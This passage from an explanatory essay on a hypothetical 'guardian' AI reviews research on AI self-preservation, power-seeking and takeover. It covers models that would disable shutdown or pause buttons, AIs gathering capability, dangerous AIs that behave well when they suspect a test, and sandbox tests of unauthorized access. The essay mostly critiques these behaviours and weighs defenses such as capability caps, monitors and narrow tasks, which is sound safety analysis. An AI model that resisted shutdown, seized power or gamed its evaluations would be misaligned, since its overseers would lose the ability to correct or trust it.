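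The town's keyholders may likewise stop looking out of the window if the AI's alarms have been right for ten years. Oberman finds that an externally set cap on influence limits how much a person's guarantee can shrink, and that frequently resetting the AI's memory removes its incentive to build up people's reliance on it. Neither remedy restores what people have already lost.

### Making human power the goal

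Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham go further and make people's power the thing the AI tries to increase. They set out the idea in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and revised it in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The AI needs no information about what any particular person wants. It considers a wide range of goals that people might have and estimates each person's chance of reaching each one, given how people really behave. With the parameter values used below, the main formulas are:

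person's power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching goal)²

everyone's power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−person's power)

The first formula sums over goals, and the second sums over people. Power is measured in bits. Someone who can choose for certain between two outcomes has 1 bit of power, and someone who can choose between 1,024 has 10. Squaring each goal's chance of success gives more weight to reliable success, so four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

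The second formula gives the most weight to the weakest people. If one person has 4 bits and another has 1, the total is 0.83. Giving the weaker person one more bit raises the total by 0.85, compared with 0.08 for the stronger person. Another formula adds up these totals over time, with extra weight on the worst periods.

Heitzig and Potham want this to protect everyone's last remaining choice. When two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one of them can make up for taking the other's only bit. That protection weakens quickly as the population grows. In a town of 10,000 people with 10 bits each, the AI could lock one person up, leaving them a single option, and make up for it by giving everybody else 11% more goals they can reach. Designers can raise a parameter to prevent such trades, but protecting one person's last bit against any gain to 9,999 others would mean raising it from 1 to about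 13.3. The AI's objective would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

In the 2025 test, a robot shared a small grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the setting had only one person and one robot, and the robot couldn't gain anything at the person's expense.

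Heitzig and Potham also derive theoretically how such an AI would treat people's orders. It would make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation, because people make mistakes. If people err 10% of the time and the discount rate is 0.99, it would ask once before acting. Both behaviours would be useful in a guardian that takes orders from keyholders.

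### Pausing and destroying the AI

An AI with this goal has a reason to protect people, because dead or injured people can reach fewer goals. It also has a reason to protect itself, because people can do less without its help.

Heitzig and Potham concluded in 2025 that such an AI would usually disable a button that destroyed it and leave a pause button working, but might disable the pause button too if it believed it greatly increased people's power. The 2026 paper gives precise conditions. For example, if people have 100 bits of power while the AI is running and 90 while it isn't, the AI disables the destroy button unless people are very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press it on fewer than about one in eleven steps.

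That limit falls as the AI becomes more useful. If people had only 50 bits without the AI, the limit under the same equations would be one or two steps in a hundred. A guardian is most useful during an attack, but that is also when its owners might most urgently want to stop it, for instance because it had mistaken a demonstration for an invasion.

Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to protect itself. They aren't sure that refusing to be paused is undesirable, since the AI would refuse only when that increased human power as the formula measures it. This reasoning assumes that the formula and the AI's forecasts are right, but people usually want to pause an AI because they doubt one or the other.

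### The gap between people and the AI

The goal contains no term for the AI's own power. In Heitzig and Potham's example, an AI does research and shares all its findings, but only the AI can understand some of them, so people gain a little power and the AI gains much more. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power-seeking, and think it debatable whether it is a problem if people's power also grows.

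A large gap in power between a guardian AI and the people it protects is probably a problem. If the town's AI raised everyone's power by 1 bit and its own by 20, the residents would be better off that day. But they would also be much less able to stop the AI if they changed their minds about it or a fault altered its behaviour. The main formula doesn't account for this unless the AI's model of the world includes some chance that the AI itself will go wrong.

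Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers build into the model a small, fixed chance that the AI becomes corrupt and starts to minimise human power. The AI would then avoid giving itself capabilities that would be terrible if a corrupted successor had them. This brings adversarial power back into the calculation and lets the designers, rather than the AI, set the chance of betrayal. No experiment has yet tested the suggestion.

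### Bystanders

A guardian usually works for someone specific, such as a town or a country. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects others. They measured empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect what situation arises a few steps later. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment than they would have alongside an assistant that acts at random.

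Each test took place on a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each kind in two ways, to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

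| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Some stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and some left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move randomly, so it gained less from freezing them.

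The most capable assistant was therefore either the least or the most harmful, depending on its training. These worlds were tiny, and the bystanders never adapted or fought back. The comparison with a random assistant may also understate the harm, since a random assistant may block or freeze people too. Still, a guardian could protect one town by closing the roads its neighbours use, or keep everybody else at home to make intruders easier to spot.

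Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but say the right weights are unsettled.

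### Caring coefficients

An earlier paper, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), made those weights explicit. It added to an agent's reward the rewards that others could expect to earn, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient". Unlike AUP, this method accounts for how well other agents, with different abilities, could reach their goals.

They tested it in a workshop game with a single key. Two agents each needed the key to build a box, and they lost a point for every step. With a caring coefficient below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, losing 24 points while the other lost 123. Above that, it lost one more point by returning the key, and the other agent's loss fell to 33, so a very small amount of concern prevented most of the harm. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let the other go first, losing 33 points while the other lost 25.

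Too much concern for one party caused a different problem in another example, where a path to the exit ran through somebody's garden. With a coefficient of 1 for the garden's owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. A guardian might similarly restrict a whole town to protect whoever it worried about most.

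One version of the method counts losses compared with the starting state but gives no credit for improvements. This would suit a guardian better than most alternatives, because it would earn credit for stopping an attack but not for reorganising the town to make it happier. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that some versions give an agent a reason never to finish, since the penalty for its effects on others arrives only at the end, so a guardian with an expiry date might keep postponing it. The researchers also admit that they have no realistic way to learn what others value, or to compare one person's rewards with another's.

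### Cameras that protect and restrict

Surveillance can give people options and take others away. Suppose each resident of the town has 1,024 possible goals and could reach any one of them with 98% probability, because there is a 2% chance of an attack that would make them all impossible. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, each resident has 9.94 bits of power. Cameras on every street would prevent the attack, but residents would no longer dare to pursue 20 of their goals, such as meeting a journalist or organising a strike. They would be certain of reaching any of the remaining 1,004, so their measured power would rise to 9.97 bits.

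The formula therefore counts the cameras as a gain in human power, and would do so until they took more than 40 goals from each resident. It ignores which goals people lose, because Heitzig and Potham require it to treat all goals alike, so standing for mayor counts the same as eating at a particular café. The total also depends on how finely someone divides the list, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge leaves room for mistakes and manipulation. If the list has 900 goals about leisure and five about politics, an AI could abolish politics with very little loss of measured human power.

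One-step adversarial power has the opposite weakness. It might treat a complete surveillance system as almost harmless, because the AI must find a person before it can harm them, and that takes more than one step. Over several steps, with a force available to act on what the cameras show, the same system could be the most dangerous thing in the town. Its adversarial power depends on what else the AI controls, so designers would have to calculate it for the cameras and the force together.

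### Options that a guardian expects to save

The 2% chance of an attack matters more than anything else in the camera example, and the AI would normally be the one to estimate it. If the cameras prevent the attack for certain, the formula approves of them as long as the share of goals they remove is less than 1 − (1 − c)², where c is the chance of an attack:

| Estimated chance of attack | Share of people's goals the AI may remove to prevent it |
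|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 75% |

The share is almost twice the risk when the risk is small, because the formula squares the chances in order to reward reliability. An AI that put the risk at 50% could take three-quarters of everyone's goals and still record an increase in human power. Even without lying, a guardian that had learned to look for threats might overestimate them, and whenever it succeeded, there would be no attack to show whether its estimate had been right.

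Heitzig and Potham similarly worry that training could give the AI a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, which would lead to wishful thinking, particularly about how people behave. A guardian AI, for example, might underestimate how much people mind the cameras and overestimate the number of attackers. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to try to break the whole approach.

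A fixed chance of corruption would help only in part. If a corrupted AI would leave residents as badly off as an attack, the AI would build its force only when it thought an attack more likely than its own corruption. With the chance of corruption set at 5%, it wouldn't build the force if it estimated the risk of attack at 2%, but it still would at 50%.

Another option in the 2026 paper is to forbid any action that would reduce long-run human power below its present level. This constrains an AI that wants to trade people's options for some other goal, but a guardian could pass the test by forecasting that its cameras would preserve more human power than they took away. If a real epidemic were coming, every available action, including doing nothing, might reduce that power, in which case the rule would permit none of them.

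Adversarial power is less vulnerable to this argument because it doesn't count what the AI expects to save. A force that could reduce the residents to 2 has a power of 8, whatever threats the AI forecasts. Designers could therefore cap adversarial power and let people outside the AI estimate the threats. Outside estimates work for fires and floods, where insurers and engineers have long records. For a threat that has never occurred, such as a new kind of engineered virus, the AI's estimate may be the only detailed one.

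## What a build-up of capability reveals about its purpose

A cap on adversarial power limits the harm an AI could do, whatever it intends. The people the AI protects would still like to know its intentions, and the obvious evidence is its conduct. However, mathematical work on power-seeking suggests that an AI with almost any goal might keep gathering vehicles, data and computing power, so this behaviour may not mean that it is preparing to take over, even if it looks that way.

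### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with Pac-Man. Suppose the player can either run into a ghost and die at once, or stay alive and reach a cherry or an apple. A goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order, so there are six possible goals. The player does best to die under the two goals that give death the 10, and to stay alive under the four that give it to a fruit. If there were 99 fruits, 99% of goals would favour staying alive, even though none of them values life for its own sake.

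Turner and colleagues, who defined POWER as average attainable utility over many goals, proved a general version of this. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and everything it could do after choosing the narrower one has a counterpart after choosing the wider one. For any goal, at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards to different states favour the wider option as favour the narrower one. They also showed that, for most goals, an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future avoids shutdown, because being off is a single state that leads nowhere else.

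The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best possible plan and can observe the full state of its world, and that this world has a finite number of states. The options on the two roads must also match exactly, and irregular randomness can spoil the match. Even when all these conditions hold, most goals can be better served by a state with less POWER, because POWER is an average and a state can score highly by being extremely good for a few goals.

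Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent plans perfectly. They require only that it be retargetable. Roughly, this means that whenever the agent would choose from a small set of outcomes, swapping some of its settings (such as its training rewards) would make it choose from a larger set instead. If there are always n different swaps that do this, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

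Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. One well-known learning algorithm never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it anywhere else. A better explorer could find a key in the first room and a sword in a room nearby. This explorer stays in the first room if the key is worth more, but leaves if the designer swaps the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve, in which case better training would produce more agents that gather power.

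They also list cases where their results aren't worrying, such as an AI whose goals match people's, like a map-making robot when people want it to keep itself running. A guardian AI with the right goals would be another such case, so the theorems predict that it will build up its capabilities for much the same reason as a dangerous AI.

### How much a build-up should raise suspicion

Suppose the town thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI is dangerous. Among 1,000 such AIs, 100 would be dangerous and 900 protective. If 90% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the protective ones build up their capabilities, that makes 90 dangerous AIs and 720 protective ones. Seeing a build-up would then raise the town's estimate from 10% to 90 in 810, or about 11%.

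The town learns much more by asking the AI to give some of its capacity back. Suppose 60% of dangerous AIs would refuse, compared with 3% of protective ones, which might refuse by mistake or because they thought the order was forged. That would be 60 dangerous AIs and 27 protective ones, so a refusal raises the chance to 60 in 87, or 69%. Other kinds of conduct fall in between:

| What the AI does | Dangerous AIs that do this | Protective AIs that do this | Chance that the AI is dangerous |
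|---|---|---|---|
| Builds up | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Doesn't build up | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Builds far more than its job needs | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Refuses to give capacity back | 60% | 3% | 69% |
| Gives capacity back | 40% | 97% | 4% |

These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows that the strength of the evidence depends on how differently the two kinds of AI behave. Conduct that both find useful is almost no evidence of which kind an AI is, however alarming it looks.

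Giving capacity back is only slightly reassuring. It leaves the chance of a takeover at 4%, and on the earlier figures the town should switch the AI off if that chance is above 0.4%. If each answer were independent, asking repeatedly would help, and four cooperative answers would bring the chance down to about 0.3%. But a dangerous AI that gave its equipment back the first time probably did so on purpose and would do it again. If the same 40% of dangerous AIs cooperate every time, the chance never falls below 4%.

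### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems show how real AI systems are likely to behave. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that most agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

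He also argues that the count of goals depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose an AI can reach three outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down. If every way of assigning rewards is equally likely, shutting down is best for 25% of goals. Then replace the off state with "Dreamland", a set of 97 harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. By the same count, Dreamland is best for 97% of goals. If the theorems describe real agents, designers could prevent trouble by building a Dreamland. But if real agents would see that Dreamland is just another way of being off, we can't predict what they will do by counting outcomes.

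Thorstad's other main objection concerns the reassigned rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would be a robber, but this doesn't mean that Thorstad came close to becoming one. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, as training does for an AI. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an AI's designers, although real designers use judgment. He adds that the theorems treat an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity while modelling it with methods too simple to describe human thought.

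These are good objections to using the theorems as forecasts. Turner and colleagues accept part of them, noting that some reassignments are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But they think it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will gather resources at others' expense.

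If Thorstad is right, watching for a build-up is more useful in general. Suppose an AI built to translate documents starts collecting computing power. If 10% of such translators are dangerous, and perhaps 30% of the dangerous ones but only 0.5% of the harmless ones would do this, the chance that this one is dangerous rises to 87%. His objections make much less difference for a guardian, because the case for its build-up doesn't depend on the theorems. Warning times are short, so even a guardian with excellent values has to prepare in advance.

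### What kind of power an AI prefers

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. If the option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

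The prediction often fails when a choice involves trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise any one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and dreads the tenth prefers the veto, because the boost would leave an 8% chance of the tenth. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney proves from a case like this that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

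This is a problem for a general theory of power-seeking, but it is useful to the town. A guardian resembles the agent that wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes, while many usurpers would resemble the one that wants a particular outcome. If the AI could have either the right to block any purchase of explosives or the right to appoint the police chief, its choice might reveal more about its purpose than the size of its force would.

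The difference fades as the available power grows. Someone who could almost certainly bring about any outcome could use that power for prevention or conquest, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world with many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky, he thinks the theory may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. The choices of an AI that guards one town among many may therefore reveal its aims, whereas a worldwide guardian such as Goertzel's AI Nanny would have reason to accept nearly total power whatever its aims.

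### Gaining power and taking it from others

Tarsney points out that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss. If friends ordering a pizza would each happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. This seems a weak safeguard, because an AI might prefer a few reliable options to many that depend on people's cooperation. But Gallow's argument is another reason not to treat a build-up of capability as evidence of a planned takeover.

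The town should therefore pay most attention to conduct that reduces other people's power without improving protection. If the AI buys a second fire engine, it becomes more capable without making anyone else less so. If it also learns the keyholders' codes, it gains nothing an honest guardian would need while the keyholders are available. Protective AIs would rarely do that, so it would be strong evidence that the AI has some purpose other than protection, even if the codes added little to its measured power.

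### When defensive weapons look different

Governments have long had to judge whether a neighbour that is building up its army means to attack. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A country that arms itself for safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and all may end up in an arms race that none wanted.

The dilemma is much milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Peaceful countries can then recognise one another, and an aggressor has to reveal itself by building weapons for attack, which gives the others time to respond. Fortresses and fixed guns can hold off an invader but can't occupy a neighbour's land. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for an invader to supply its troops and harder for Russia to invade.

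It also helps if defending takes fewer resources than attacking, because each side can then be safe with a smaller force than its rival's. If attacking takes far fewer, even a peaceful country may buy offensive weapons, and in a crisis it has a reason to strike first. Before the First World War, most European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, which pressed both sides to move quickly. A guardian AI that had to stop a hostile AI might be in the same position if its best defence were to disable the other system first, and its attack would look like an aggressor's to an outside observer.

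Countries have tried to agree on forces that could defend but not attack. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy 60% the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". By 1930, Japan wanted 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers. When the United States insisted on 60%, Japan's spokesman said the extra margin would make an American attack possible. American naval officers agreed that it would threaten Japan's control of its home waters. But the United States also had to defend the Philippines, and any fleet strong enough to do that could threaten Japan.

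The Japanese asked whether a force was larger than its stated purpose required. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, asked the same question in January 1939, when Benito Mussolini assured him that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His suspicion was right, but such suspicions are often wrong because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others. A guardian's needs can also be hard to judge from outside, as with the missile shield that needs 7,800 satellites to stop ten missiles.

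Even defensive equipment can help an aggressor. In 1936, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, Central European countries would realise that France could no longer enter German territory, and would change their foreign policies. The forts couldn't attack anyone, but they protected Germany while it threatened others. A guardian AI's backup power and armoured control centre could similarly protect it from people who might want to stop it.

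### The cost of pretending

A signal of peaceful intentions is useful if an aggressor loses much more by sending it than a peaceful party does. Choosing the interceptor drones that can't leave the airspace above the power station is such a signal. Suppose the town offers its AI either the interceptors or the general force, with no impact penalty. Each is worth 0.4 to a guardian, so a guardian loses nothing by choosing the interceptors. The general force is worth 4 to a usurper and the interceptors only 0.1, so a usurper that chose the interceptors would give up 3.9.

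A usurper that knows people are watching may give up the general force anyway. Suppose it expects only a 25% chance of keeping the force if it asks for it, because the town would probably become suspicious and switch the usurper off. Asking is then worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. If it takes the interceptors instead, it expects a 30% chance that the town will come to trust it and hand over the general force later, so the interceptors are worth 0.1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.3. The usurper therefore takes the interceptors and behaves exactly like a guardian.

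A permanent concession is harder to fake. If choosing the interceptors meant that the town would never build a general force, the interceptors would be worth only 0.1 to the usurper, and it would do better to take the risk. The Russian railways were a good signal partly because changing thousands of miles of track would have taken so long. This suggests that an AI reveals more by helping to dismantle equipment for good than by returning it to a depot where the AI could borrow it again. But a permanent concession may have a downside for a guardian too, since the town might one day need the general force.

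### Developers' written rules

Companies that build AI systems publish descriptions of how they want those systems to behave, and people can compare an AI's conduct with these descriptions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The company warns that a model's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

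Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A guardian AI would probably be one of these, so it would need its own rules. Those rules would have to specify how much equipment the guardian may acquire, because an instruction to prevent catastrophes doesn't settle that.

A natural rule for any AI is to acquire no more access, money or computing power than its task needs. The rule is easy to apply to a coding agent fixing one bug. The agent may need to read a few files and run some tests, but it has no reason to collect other programs' passwords. Once the bug is fixed, it no longer needs any access it still has.

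An open-ended task has no such limit. Suppose the town's guardian stops 99% of attacks with ten response crews, and must double its crews for each tenfold cut in the share of attacks that succeed. It needs 20 crews to stop 99.9% and 80 to stop 99.999%. At each stage it can truthfully say that its task requires the extra crews. It could also justify more by predicting larger attacks or shorter warnings. Because the job never ends, it never has to return anything.

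People can restore the limit by defining the task more narrowly. For example, they might ask the guardian to stop 99.9% of attacks of kinds they have listed, using at most 20 crews, for one year. The guardian would then have to ask them for a 21st crew. If it acquired one without asking, it would be breaking a rule that an honest guardian has little reason to break. The drawback is that some attacks will be larger than people expected, and the guardian may not have enough crews to stop them.

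### Tests of conduct

Thorstad is fairly optimistic that capable AI systems will understand why they shouldn't seize power. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knew the right answer, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing its own goal, because a dangerous system could give the same answer without setting back that goal.

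Testers could learn more by watching what a model does. They could put it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and deliberately leave a gap in the restrictions. Then they could count how often the model used passwords or files from outside without permission.

If a model did this in 3% of scenarios, that wouldn't show that it wanted power, since it might have borrowed a password just to finish its task. But a guardian would have many opportunities to do the same. If it faced 50 situations like those in the test, each with an independent 3% risk, it would have a 78% chance of overstepping at least once.

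Evidence from ordinary work usefully supplements tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report that describes unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and in the company's internal use. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to take control of anything important, so even a long clean record may be weak evidence of what it would do with an armed force.

### When the AI suspects a test

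A good test result is harder to interpret if the AI suspected it was being tested. Thorstad acknowledges that an AI with bad goals may have reason to deceive people about them, and behaving well whenever it suspected a test would be an easy way to do that.

Suppose a dangerous AI would take forbidden access in 40% of situations it believed were real but in only 3% of those it suspected were tests. If it was suspicious in 95% of the test scenarios, testers would see it take access in about 5% of them. In 200 scenarios, they would expect about ten violations from the dangerous AI and six from a harmless AI with a steady rate of 3%, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

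An AI that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently because of it. If it commits few violations, it may be well behaved, or it may be behaving well because it suspects a test, and the low rate can't settle which. Testers could make their scenarios more realistic, but this would be particularly difficult for a guardian AI, because a convincing test of whether it would seize a town might have to give it a real chance to do so.

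Researchers could avoid this problem if they could read an AI's purposes directly from its internal activity. Thorstad notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret, despite recent advances, so a monitor that did this would make mistakes. Suppose it flagged 80% of dangerous AIs and 5% of harmless ones. If the town started with a 10% probability that its guardian was dangerous, a flag would raise it to 64%, and a clean result would lower it to about 2%, still five times the level at which the town should switch the guardian off.
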